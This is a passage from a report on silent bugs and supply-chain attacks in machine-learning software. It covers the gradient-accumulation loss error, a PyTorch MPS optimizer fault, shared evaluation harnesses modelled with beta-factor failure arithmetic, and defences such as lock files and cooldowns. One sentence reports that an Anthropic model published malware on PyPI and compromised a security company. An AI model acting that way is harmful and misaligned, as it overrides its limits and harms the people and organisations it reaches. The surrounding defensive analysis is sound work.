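Code written for the old format typically takes the first item, `output[0]`, to get the activations for every prompt in a batch. In the new format, the same expression selects the activations for the first prompt only. Python accepts the expression in both formats. A researcher who meant to remove a pattern from 32 prompts could therefore remove it from one, see little change in the average result and conclude that the pattern was unimportant.

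Dumas's library, nnterp, detected the change on release day because it checks the shape of each layer's output whenever it loads a model. Researchers without such a check had to spot the problem from odd-looking results. Dumas does not estimate how many experiments the change affected or by how much.

The Transformers developers had changed their package deliberately, and the failures appeared in code that relied on the old format. This pattern is common. In a 2023 study of dependency bugs in deep-learning software by Huang and colleagues, half of the bugs appeared in a different dependency from the one that had introduced them.

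Activations can also differ by design. TransformerLens's older model class, HookedTransformer, rearranges a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyze, so its activations do not match those from Transformers. The class that TransformerLens recommends in version 3.0 keeps the original weights and matches Transformers, unless the user turns on a mode that restores the older class's activations. A researcher who switches to the new class may get different activations from the same model, even if neither class has a bug.

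Mistakes can also change results. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists frequent causes of a mismatch with Transformers. The most common is a wrong setting in the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text. Another is a missing scaling step for the inputs of models such as Gemma.

### Weights that stopped updating on Apple hardware

Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a model's activations into parts that may correspond to recognizable concepts. An encoder converts each activation into a long list of values, most of them zero, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from that list. In *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, Simon (2025) describes training a sparse autoencoder on a MacBook and seeing the training loss, a measure of the network's error, stop improving much too early.

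Simon had trained the same design successfully months earlier, but the code and its dependencies had changed since then, and Simon could not recreate the earlier environment. Without a working version to compare against, Simon spent days adjusting settings and rewriting the loss function.

Simon looked at the weights and found that the decoder's changed after every training step, while the encoder's stayed at exactly their starting values. The encoder was receiving gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. A simpler optimizer used them correctly, but Adam, the one Simon was using, did not.

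Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. For the encoder, the average of the squares was zero everywhere, which should be impossible because some gradients were above two million.

Switching to higher-precision numbers appeared to solve the problem, which suggested that rounding was the cause. But Apple's graphics processor doesn't support those numbers, so Simon had also moved the calculation to the computer's main processor. When Simon ran it there at the original precision, the weights updated normally. The fault was therefore in PyTorch's MPS backend, the code that runs calculations on Apple's graphics processor.

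Simon's program had set the encoder's initial weights to a transposed copy of the decoder's, with the rows and columns swapped. PyTorch transposes an array by changing the order in which it reads the numbers, without moving them in memory. On Apple's processor, two of the operations Adam uses, `addcmul_` and `addcdiv_`, could not write to an array transposed this way. They put the right values in a temporary array but never copied them back to the original.

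PyTorch 2.4 corrected both operations in July 2024, more than a year before Simon published the account. Users of older PyTorch versions could avoid the fault by storing the weights in the usual order or upgrading to macOS 15. As of PyTorch 2.10, some related operations, which fill an array with random numbers, still had the same fault on older versions of macOS. Simon submitted a correction for these.

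At least six of the eight tools compared earlier install PyTorch, but few of their users would have encountered this bug, because it required an Apple computer, an affected version of PyTorch, weights stored in an unusual order and an optimizer that used the faulty operations. Under those conditions, the encoder stopped learning while the decoder could still learn. A researcher with no earlier runs for comparison might therefore have accepted the result and blamed its poor quality on sparse autoencoders as a method.

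EleutherAI warns lm-eval users that the MPS backend may have "correctness issues" and recommends checking that a model gives the same output on the CPU and on MPS. This check is sensible for an evaluation, but it would not have found Simon's bug, which affected only weight updates during training.

### The gradient-accumulation error

A more widely shared error was in how training software averaged the loss. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts each token, and each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over a batch of text. If the batch is too large for the processor's memory, the software can divide it into mini-batches, add up their gradients and update the weights once. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch together.

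Suppose a batch has G mini-batches. Let S₁ be the total loss in the first, m₁ the number of tokens it contains, and so on. The correct average is:

(S₁ + S₂ + … + S_G) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_G)

Many training programs instead calculated an average for each mini-batch and then averaged those:

(S₁/m₁ + S₂/m₂ + … + S_G/m_G) / G

The two formulas agree if every mini-batch has the same number of tokens, but otherwise they usually don't. If one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1, the correct average is:

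(10 × 2 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.1

The faulty method gives:

(2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5

The faulty average is 36 percent too high. It also gives half the weight to the 10 tokens in the short mini-batch, which are a tenth of the text, so each of them counts nine times as much as a token in the long mini-batch.

This could matter for safety training because refusals tend to be short. Suppose a batch contains a 20-token refusal and a 400-token answer, each in its own mini-batch. The faulty method gives each token of the refusal 20 times as much weight as a token of the answer. A laboratory that has to split its batches to fit them in memory might then train a more cautious model than a laboratory that uses the same data and settings but doesn't need to split them.

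A researcher named Zhaofeng noticed the problem in 2021, according to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024 by comparing training runs that should have matched. The runs with gradient accumulation had a higher loss. Some people blamed rounding, but the gap remained when researchers added up the gradients at higher precision.

Unsloth then trained a model with five different mini-batch sizes while keeping the total batch at 16 texts. The loss was higher with more mini-batches. When Unsloth stopped dividing by the number of tokens, all five loss curves matched, so the division had to be the cause.

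Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss, but the proof assumes that each mini-batch has the same total loss whatever its length. If the 10 tokens in the example had a mean loss of 1 and the 90 tokens a mean loss of 2, the faulty average would be 1.5, below the correct 1.9. The loss was probably too high in practice because tokens in short texts have less context and are harder to predict.

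To see whether the error affected the trained model, Unsloth compared the final weights of a small add-on network with those from full-batch training. The distance between the two sets of weights grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of mini-batches increased. Unsloth attributes 0.0068 to unavoidable rounding, so the error moved the weights about three to four times as far as rounding did. Unsloth did not report whether the models behaved differently.

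Unsloth called the problem universal, though the only trainers it identified were its own and Hugging Face's. It wrote that other frameworks were working on fixes. TRL's trainers, which wrap the Transformers trainer, would have had the error too. The error had existed since at least 2021. By 17 October 2024, two days after its announcement, Unsloth had worked with Hugging Face on a correction to the Transformers trainer.

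According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the trainer now divides the total loss by the number of tokens to be predicted across all the mini-batches. A custom loss function has to accept this count and divide by it. Otherwise, the trainer divides by the number of mini-batches, and the old error returns if the function averages the loss within each one.

Similar mistakes have appeared since. In *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of Transformers 4.46.1 reported a much larger loss with gradient accumulation than without it, though another user found that the development version no longer inflated the loss. *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* corrects a different mistake in DeepSpeed, a package for training on many processors. When a loss combined two passes through the same model, DeepSpeed divided the gradient from only one pass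 by the number of mini-batches. With eight mini-batches, the gradient from the other pass would have been eight times too large.

### Faults in the packages beneath a training framework

Amazon uses a system called Plumbline to check training software before its teams start long runs. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Plumbline*) used it in September and October 2026 to test three training frameworks on five models, most of them newly released. They found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. In 27 of the 61, the cause was in one of the framework's dependencies, usually Megatron-LM or a package that adapts new models for it.

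| Model | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | the loss ignored the token that ends a reply | training did not teach the model to stop |
| gpt-oss-20b | the loader swapped rows and columns in some weights | the loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | the software combined gradients across processors twice | some weights received eight times the correct gradient |
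| GLM-5.3-Flash | a resumed run lost count of its training steps | the loss differed by up to 3.7%, compared with 0.02% between normal runs |

In another case, the software stored weights in bfloat16, and updates that were too small were lost to rounding. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a training step, 92 percent kept their old value. This looks like Simon's bug on a larger scale, although it came from rounding and didn't depend on Apple hardware.

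Loss can fall even when training is broken, though researchers often take a falling loss as a sign that training is working. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that had passed Wen and colleagues' check for stable training. The gpt-oss-20b run began with scrambled weights, but its loss still fell because the model was learning to compensate. A laboratory that tested a safety method with such a run could conclude that the method doesn't work, when the model had never been trained properly.

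### How often framework bugs are silent

Any count of silent bugs leaves out the ones nobody has noticed. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), the first study devoted to them, examined 1,168 reports about TensorFlow and its companion library Keras and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In a survey, 103 TensorFlow users generally agreed that such bugs have a significant impact.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues examined 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks and found that 24.3 percent gave incorrect results without a crash. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers five engines, including vLLM, and reports that more than 35 percent of bugs had symptoms other than a crash.

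The most detailed figures are for torch.compile, which PyTorch uses to convert a model into faster code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them, torch.compile had produced wrong outputs without raising an error. One bug of this type prevented OLMo, an open language model, from training properly.

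| Source | Bugs counted | Share that were silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks | 24.3% |
| *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* | bugs in five inference engines | over 35% (all non-crash symptoms) |
| Li and colleagues | 296 high-priority PyTorch reports | 19% (torch.compile only) |
| Wen and colleagues | 61 problems found by testing training software | 52% |

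These shares aren't directly comparable. The figure for inference engines includes gibberish and endless repetition, which many users would notice. The PyTorch figure leaves out silent errors in the rest of the package, but it may be high because developers are more likely to prioritize a bug that corrupts results.

The shares in all but the last row come mainly from bugs that someone happened to notice and report. People report crashes more readily than slightly wrong numbers, so those shares are probably too low. Wen and colleagues searched systematically and found a higher share, which fits this explanation. They also tested new models with unusual designs, where mistakes of every kind are more likely.

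Automated testing still misses many silent bugs. Li and colleagues tried five leading tools for testing deep-learning compilers on a set of known silent bugs in torch.compile, and together the tools found 33.8 percent. They found none of the bugs in the step where the compiler works out which operations a model performs. Li and colleagues then built their own testing tool around the patterns they had seen and found 23 more silent bugs in recent versions of torch.compile. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority.

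## Could one fault affect many laboratories at once?

A fault in one package could give several laboratories the same wrong safety result, but only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The laboratories use the same package.
2. They have a faulty version of it installed.
3. The fault affects the calculation that produces the result.
4. The laboratories' ordinary checks miss it.
5. The errors point the same way, so the laboratories' results agree.

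The chance that a fault meets all five conditions is the product of the chance of each one, given that those before it hold. If each had a 50 percent chance, a fault would meet all five about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Nobody has measured the actual probabilities, and they differ greatly between malicious releases and honest bugs. Theft needs fewer conditions, since a package can steal credentials from several laboratories without changing any calculation.

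### Shared packages and private copies

Some of the best-known independent evaluators now use the same harness, Inspect. METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and has built its own open-source platform on top of it, according to a statement published by the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* announces a similar choice. Apollo had run tens of thousands of test samples in its own framework but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. If these two groups and the UK institute all reported that a model had failed a test, one fault in Inspect could explain all three results.

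The companies that build the strongest models reveal much less about their internal tools. Some may use private forks, which are copies of public packages that they maintain separately. A fork avoids faults added to the public version after the copy was made, but it keeps older faults and misses later corrections unless somebody imports them. A harness written from scratch gives better protection, although in experiments independent programmers have often made the same mistakes.

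### Which versions the laboratories install

PyPI usually removes malicious releases within hours, so several laboratories that rarely install packages are unlikely to all install one by chance. The March LiteLLM releases were available for 2 hours 32 minutes. A laboratory that reinstalls its packages once a day, at a random time and without pins, would have had about an 11 percent chance of installing a malicious release in that period. The chance that five such laboratories all did so would be about 1 in 76,000. But an automated system that reinstalls unpinned packages every hour would have been certain to install one.

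Even a leading laboratory can install a malicious release soon after it appears. On 31 March 2026, an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript package. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to a workflow setting that pointed to a movable version label instead of a fixed one, and to the lack of a minimum age for new packages. About six weeks later, another malicious JavaScript release reached two employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company had been introducing a minimum age since the Axios attack, but those two computers did not have it yet.

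A single bad release also does less damage when laboratories use different versions. FutureSearch notes that anyone who used a lock file from before the March attack was safe, however loose the project's own version requirements were.

Neither form of protection works well against an accidental bug. PyPI quarantines malware, but not a version that calculates an average incorrectly. The gradient-accumulation error lasted for years, so a laboratory could have upgraded many times without escaping it. Researchers also have a good reason to use the same versions as each other. A laboratory that repeats another's test may copy its lock file to rule out software as the cause of any difference in results, but doing so also copies any bugs in those versions.

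### Whether the fault changes a result

The attackers behind the known compromises of AI packages wanted credentials or computing power. In the October attack on LiteLLM, for example, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the upload to see which AI models they could access. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, less than half of PyPI's count for the March releases.

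This record is only partly reassuring. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) reports that a workshop for the US Air Force concluded that a hostile state is unlikely to attempt subtle attacks while obvious ones work, so current attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

The attackers now also include AI models. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI and compromised a security company. According to *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026), Anthropic attributed this to biased reasoning and recklessness. Most credential theft is instead motivated by profit.

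Stolen credentials can also help an attacker alter software later. The workflow that ran the malicious Axios release had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI's Mac applications as genuine. An attacker who obtained the certificate could have signed their own code as OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably did not obtain it, and found no evidence of altered software in either incident.

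The harm an accidental bug can do depends on where it is. A bug in the scorer can change every score the harness produces, while a bug in code that the harness never runs is harmless.

### Missed errors that agree

A laboratory's ordinary checks catch crashes and absurd outputs more easily than plausible wrong numbers. Researchers often find such numbers by comparing two programs, as they did with the MMLU scores in 2023. Laboratories that share software lose this comparison, which is the check most likely to find a silent error.

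When a shared fault gives two laboratories the same wrong result, the match can look like confirmation. For example, a second laboratory that ran LLaMA 65B through the same version of lm-eval would have got the same low MMLU score. The padding fault reported for Gemma 4 could instead give two laboratories different wrong answers, and they might notice the disagreement.

Of the known faults, the gradient-accumulation error and the change to layer outputs in Transformers 4.54 come closest to meeting all five conditions. But Unsloth and Dumas, who described them, did not count the affected laboratories or trace either fault to a particular safety decision.

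### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design nuclear plants and other hazardous systems face a similar problem. They install spare components so that one failure does no harm, but a single cause can disable all the spares. In 1974, nuclear engineers introduced the beta-factor model to estimate this risk. As Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat explain in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, it divides each component's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

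Independent failures: λ₁ = (1 − β)λ

Common-cause failures: λ₂ = βλ

Here, β is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the model's basic form, a common cause disables every component.

The same arithmetic works for laboratories if we replace the failure rate with p, the probability that a laboratory gets a wrong result on a given test. Take five laboratories with p = 0.02 and β = 0.1. Both inputs are illustrative and do not come from data. If the laboratories' errors are independent, the probability that all five are wrong is:

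0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032, or 3.2 in a billion

If a tenth of each laboratory's errors come from a cause common to all five, it is:

(0.1 × 0.02) + (0.9 × 0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.002, or 1 in 500

The second probability is about 600,000 times the first. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so eliminating every mistake the laboratories make on their own would hardly reduce it.

Correlation does not change the expected number of wrong results, because each laboratory still has a 2 percent chance of error. It does raise the variance. For n laboratories, the variance is:

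np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The correlation between two laboratories' errors, ρ, is about 0.098 in this example.

| Five laboratories, p = 0.02 | Independent errors | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong results | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.098 | 0.136 |
| Probability that none is wrong | 90.4% | 91.1% |
| Probability that all are wrong | 3.2 in a billion | 1 in 500 |

Correlation slightly increases the chance that every laboratory is right. Over many tests, laboratories that share tools would have fewer scattered errors, but occasionally they would all be wrong together.

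The basic model fits systems with one spare fairly well, but it overestimates the risk of total failure in systems with more, because many common causes disable only some of the components. Later models use separate parameters for different numbers of simultaneous failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear risk assessments now mainly use two of these, the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models. Such a model would also suit laboratories, since they don't all install the same packages. But even if only one common fault in ten reached all five laboratories, the probability that all were wrong would be about 1 in 5,000, still some 60,000 times the probability if their errors were independent.

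β is harder to estimate. Nuclear engineers can estimate it from records of past failures, but AI laboratories publish no comparable records. Some industries instead use checklists, on which experts score defenses such as how separate or dissimilar the components are. Experts could score laboratories the same way, with the reach of their packages as one input. But without past failures to compare against, the resulting β would be little more than an informed guess.

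One value of β may not be enough. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has separate values for dangerous failures that diagnostic tests detect and for those they miss. Laboratories would need a similar distinction, because silent errors are much more likely than crashes to end up in published results.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the laboratories are answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model has passed a danger threshold. Any two that are wrong must then give the same wrong answer. If all the laboratories agree, the probability that they are wrong is:

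P(all wrong) / [P(all wrong) + P(all right)]

With the same illustrative inputs, the results are:

| Laboratories that agree | Chance they are wrong, independent errors | Chance they are wrong, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 415 |
| 5 | 1 in 280 million | 1 in 457 |

A second laboratory helps even if it shares a source of error with the first, though much less than an independent one would. Further laboratories with the same weakness add almost nothing, but one with entirely separate software would be much more useful. If it agreed with the first two, the chance that their shared result was wrong would fall from 1 in 415 to about 1 in 20,000.

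### The dispute over software monoculture

Security researchers have debated the dangers of shared software for more than twenty years. They call a group of computers that nearly all run the same software a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft had created one. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and malicious programs such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly all the computers they reached had the same weaknesses. The paper argued that spare computers protect against random failures but not against an attack that works on all of them, so it recommended using several kinds of system.

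The paper's publisher was a trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case. The association said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, replied that the conventional view "oversimplifies and misleads". Their earlier report on the Air Force workshop classifies attacks by the weakness they exploit. A monoculture helps against attacks that exploit configuration mistakes, because experts can secure one standard configuration more reliably than thousands of different ones. It worsens attacks that exploit flaws in the software itself. Where computers trust each other too much, diversity can increase the danger, because one weak machine may let an attacker into the rest.

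Birman and Schneider therefore favored a monoculture with automated diversity, in which software randomly rearranges each copy of a program without changing what it does. An attack designed for one arrangement will usually crash a differently arranged copy instead of taking it over.

Automated diversity would do little to protect Python packages. According to Schneider, the methods available in 2008 did not work for interpreted languages, which include Python. Randomly rearranging a program also would not correct a wrong formula in it. Rearrangement would not stop a malicious release either, because users install and run its code themselves.

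Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, qualified its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He pointed out that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion potential victims. Computers with the same operating system still differed in their settings, updates and defenses. He added that diversity costs money and requires expertise, and that two systems are little better than one. A network with two systems may even be less secure, because an attacker can enter through either.

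That last argument applies to theft but not to replication. Using two harnesses may give a credential thief more packages to attack, but if the harnesses have no common faults, comparing their results can reveal mistakes in either one. In the calculation above, a second independent laboratory reduced the chance of an undetected error by a factor of nearly 50.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, an accidental fault caused a large common-cause failure. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on many companies' computers, released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, and Windows computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The economic and social effects were much larger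 than this share suggests, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run essential services. A package with few users could similarly matter a great deal if those users include most of the organizations that test frontier models.

The update passed CrowdStrike's automated check because of a bug in the checking program, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike had also grown confident because four similar updates had worked as expected that spring. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main software, but not for the kind of update that failed. Evaluation harnesses have a similar gap, because they often download datasets and models when they run, and a Python lock file doesn't pin their versions.

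Recovery took far longer than withdrawing the faulty update. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online only by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The outage supports Geer and colleagues' case for diversity, since Mac and Linux computers kept working. It also supports Schneier's point that a monoculture is rarely complete, because more than 99 percent of Windows machines were unaffected. But it is weak evidence about silent errors, because the crashes were obvious and a faulty scorer could keep producing numbers without anyone noticing.

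### More users to find the faults

Sharing can also lower p, which the beta-factor example holds constant, because widely used code has more people to find and fix its faults. In statements published by the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, reports contributions from hundreds of users. LiteLLM users reported the March releases to PyPI within hours. A private harness might have only a handful of users, all trained by the person who wrote it.

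Sharing may therefore reduce p while increasing β. Suppose, for illustration, that a private harness gives a wrong result 5 percent of the time and a shared one 2 percent. A laboratory working alone is better off with the shared harness. For two laboratories, the choice hardly matters if β is 0.1, since both would be wrong 0.25 percent of the time with separate private harnesses and 0.23 percent with the shared one. For five laboratories at the same β, the chance that all are wrong is about 3 in 10 million with private harnesses and 1 in 500 with the shared one. If β were 0.5, which seems quite possible for laboratories that share a whole harness, private harnesses would be safer even for two laboratories.

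More users don't help much if the fault is hard to see. A researcher noticed the gradient-accumulation error in 2021, yet it remained in one of the most widely used training programs for three more years. Having more users probably reduces crashes and obvious mistakes much more than silent errors, so the errors left in a popular package may be the ones replication is least likely to catch.

### Theft, loud failure and silent corruption

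Simultaneous theft is the best-documented of the three dangers and is likely to happen again. One malicious release can reach thousands of organizations before anyone removes it, and it can steal data or credentials without affecting any calculation. A laboratory can also lose data through a supplier, as may have happened to Mercor's customers. In the May 2026 attack, OpenAI lost only a limited number of credentials but still had to replace the certificates for its applications.

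A bad update to numpy or huggingface-hub could break most of the tools at many laboratories at once, and an obvious failure of this kind is likely at some point. Researchers could usually fix it easily by returning to an earlier version and rerunning their tests. The risk to safety would come mainly from deadlines, because a laboratory about to release a model might skip a test that it could not run in time.

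An attacker appears unlikely to silently corrupt scores at several laboratories in any given year. The attacker would have to want false scores, keep a malicious release available long enough for several laboratories to install it, and make the changes look plausible for different tests. This judgment assumes that attackers will continue to prefer theft to falsifying scores.

An accidental bug is more likely than a deliberate one to corrupt results at several laboratories without being noticed, and such bugs have probably affected some published safety results already. Most of the resulting errors are likely to be small or limited to one model or setting. An error large enough to mislead several laboratories about whether a model is safe to release is much less likely. But it would be harder to notice because the laboratories' results would agree, so the absence of a known case is only weak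 evidence that it hasn't happened.

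## Keeping bad releases out

An existing lock file with checksums and a three-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out every malicious PyPI release of LiteLLM and agent-framework in 2026. Neither precaution requires anyone to recognize harmful code. Other measures make it harder for an attacker to publish a bad release, shorten the time it is available or limit what it can steal.

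| Measure | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | agent-framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with checksums, made before the attack | keeps it out | keeps it out | keeps it out |
| Three-day cooldown | keeps it out | keeps it out | keeps it out |
| Trusted Publishing | probably stops it | in use, did not stop it | unclear, because the attackers' access is unexplained |
| Attestation (a signed record of a file's origin) | missing, but probably missing from earlier releases too | would look valid | a missing one is a warning if earlier releases had them |
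| PyPI's quarantine | ended it after 2 h 32 min | ended it after 1 h 44 min | ended it after 31 min, then 8 min |
| Fewer dependencies | helps only those who can do without LiteLLM | helps only those who can do without LiteLLM | installing the core package alone avoids it |
| Few credentials, restricted network | limits the theft | limits the theft | limits the theft |

All of these measures are mainly useful against malicious releases. They do little against honest mistakes, which reach users through the normal release process.

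### Lock files with checksums

If a laboratory had made a lock file on 20 March 2026, the file would have pinned the LiteLLM release current that day. Installs from that file would not have included the malicious versions that appeared on 24 March.

The checksums matter as well as the version numbers. Someone who controls a mirror, a server that keeps copies of packages, could offer a different file under the same version number, but its checksum would not match. PyPI therefore warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a lock file, since it lists only names and versions. It recommends tools such as `uv lock` or `pip-compile --generate-hashes`, which also record checksums.

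A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the laboratory recorded. A laboratory that updated its lock file during an attack could have recorded the malicious version along with its correct checksum, and later installations would then have asked for the same file. For a laboratory that updates once a week at a random time, the chance of updating while a malicious release is available is:

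LiteLLM, March: 152 / 10,080 minutes ≈ 1.5 percent

LiteLLM, October: 104 / 10,080 minutes ≈ 1.0 percent

agent-framework, November: 39 / 10,080 minutes ≈ 0.4 percent

Once PyPI removes the release, an installation that needs it will normally fail, which at least reveals the problem. But a laboratory with its own mirror or cache may still receive the file. Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, advises teams to search their lock files, build logs and container images for the two bad versions.

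A Python lock file doesn't cover everything a laboratory downloads. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) reports that in October the Docker tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all pointed to malicious LiteLLM images. A laboratory that downloaded one of these images would have received the malware whatever its lock file listed. It would have been safe if it had used an image from before the attack.

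Build tools need the same care. The March attack succeeded partly because LiteLLM's developers had not pinned Trivy, the vulnerability scanner they used. PyPI advises maintainers to pin such tools to an exact commit, a fixed snapshot of the code, because someone with access to a tool's project can move a version tag to different code.

### Dependency cooldowns

A lock file protects a laboratory between updates, and a cooldown makes updates safer by having the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. If PyPI removes a malicious release before it reaches that age, a user with a cooldown never installs it. A three-day cooldown is about 28 times as long as the exposure window of the March LiteLLM releases.

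The developer William Woodruff argued for dependency cooldowns in November 2025. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) quotes his view that they are "empirically effective" and explains that attackers often have only a few hours before someone spots the malicious release.

The compromises of AI packages fit this pattern. The exposure window is known at least roughly for seven of the eight cases described earlier, and in six it was less than a day. The seventh, a fake dependency of PyTorch's nightly build, was available for about five days. A seven-day cooldown would have outlasted it, but people who install nightly builds want that day's code and are unlikely to wait a week.

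This record probably makes cooldowns look better than they are, because it includes only attacks that somebody discovered. In 2024, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux, went unnoticed for about five weeks after its release, so a one-week cooldown would not have stopped it.

Cooldowns have only recently become convenient in Python's installers. The installer uv began accepting relative ages, such as "three days", in December 2025. Pip introduced a cooldown option in January 2026 that accepted only fixed dates, and added relative ages in April, according to a list quoted by Willison. A user can now set a cooldown once in a configuration file and have it apply to every installation.

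Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, wanted all package managers to offer such a setting to give people time to respond to automated attacks. Nesbitt (2026) surveyed package managers at his request in *Package managers need to cool down*.

The main drawback of a cooldown is that it also delays security fixes. The update services Dependabot and Renovate therefore ignore cooldowns for security fixes by default. Users can also turn off the cooldown for a single installation, and uv allows exceptions for particular packages.

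These exceptions work only if someone has identified the release as a security fix. A release that corrects a scoring formula usually has no security advisory, so it waits the full three days. The delay is modest for most users, since the language-model repositories studied by Liu and colleagues took a median of 11 days to adopt a fixed version. It is more serious when attackers are already exploiting a published flaw.

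A cooldown also keeps users a little behind projects that publish often. Microsoft's *agent-framework 1.26.0* (2026) lists 33 releases in the 32 weeks between version 1.0.0 in April and version 1.26.0 in November. On the evening of the attack, 1.26.0 was five days old, so a user with a three-day cooldown would have received it, while one with a seven-day cooldown would have received 1.25.0. Inspect's ten releases in September were about two and a half days apart on average, so a three-day cooldown would usually have left its users one or two releases behind.

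### If everyone waited

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns work by "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others". People who haven't set a cooldown install the new release, some of them get hacked, and PyPI removes the release before more cautious users install it. Paterson considers this neither moral nor sustainable as a rule for everyone. If all users waited three days, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm.

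This objection depends on malware usually being found through its victims. That did happen with Ultralytics and with LiteLLM in March, when the malware crashed users' machines. But security researchers reported the malware in Telnyx, mistralai, agent-framework and the October LiteLLM release. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* states that the company detected both malicious versions within three minutes of publication. Companies that scan new releases have no reason to delay their scans, so they could still find malware even if every ordinary user had a cooldown.

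Endor Labs is describing its own product, and a fast result on one package doesn't prove that scanners find most malware. Malicious code that stays inactive until it reaches a particular kind of machine could pass a scan. If it did, users would have to discover it themselves, and a universal three-day cooldown would only delay the first infections.

Paterson's argument is stronger for accidental bugs. Malware scanners don't look for a wrong average or a badly padded prompt, so somebody has to run the new version and notice the error. A laboratory could help by trying new releases early on a machine with no valuable credentials, while keeping older versions for the tests it publishes.

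### Trusted Publishing

In March, the attackers used a stolen upload token to publish bad releases of LiteLLM. Trusted Publishing lets a project publish without storing a permanent token that an attacker could copy. Maintainers tell PyPI which repository and build workflow may publish their package. When the workflow runs, the code-hosting service confirms its identity, and PyPI issues an upload token that soon expires.

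Trusted Publishing would probably have stopped the March attack in the form it took, but malicious code running inside an authorized publishing workflow could still use that workflow's access. The compromised Trivy scanner ran in LiteLLM's build system, so the protection would have depended largely on whether LiteLLM kept scanning separate from publishing. PyPI also recommends that a person approve each release before the workflow can publish it.

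According to Park, when LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the March attack, its developers also moved releases to a separate repository, began signing their Docker images and introduced Docker Hub tags that nobody could change. All this was in place when the attacker published version 1.107.0 in October.

Jensen and Wang report that LiteLLM's approval rules at first stopped the attacker from changing the release repository to take LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. The attacker then used the account owner's stolen credential to disable those rules and made the change. The official workflow built the malicious code, and PyPI accepted it because the upload came from the right workflow.

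Trusted Publishing did not prevent the October release, but it probably made the attack more visible and easier to end. The attacker had to change the release repository and run the official workflow, and Jensen and Wang describe disabling the restrictions as the "noisier approach". Once LiteLLM's developers had removed all but one account from their GitHub organization, the attacker probably could no longer publish on PyPI. An attacker with a permanent token could have kept trying from elsewhere.

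Mozilla.ai, which offers a competitor to LiteLLM called any-llm, makes a stronger claim for the method in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026). It states that any-llm's maintainers hold no upload tokens, so an attacker who compromises a developer account cannot publish malware. This may be true of an account with limited rights, but in October the attacker had an owner's credential and could change the rules for everyone else.

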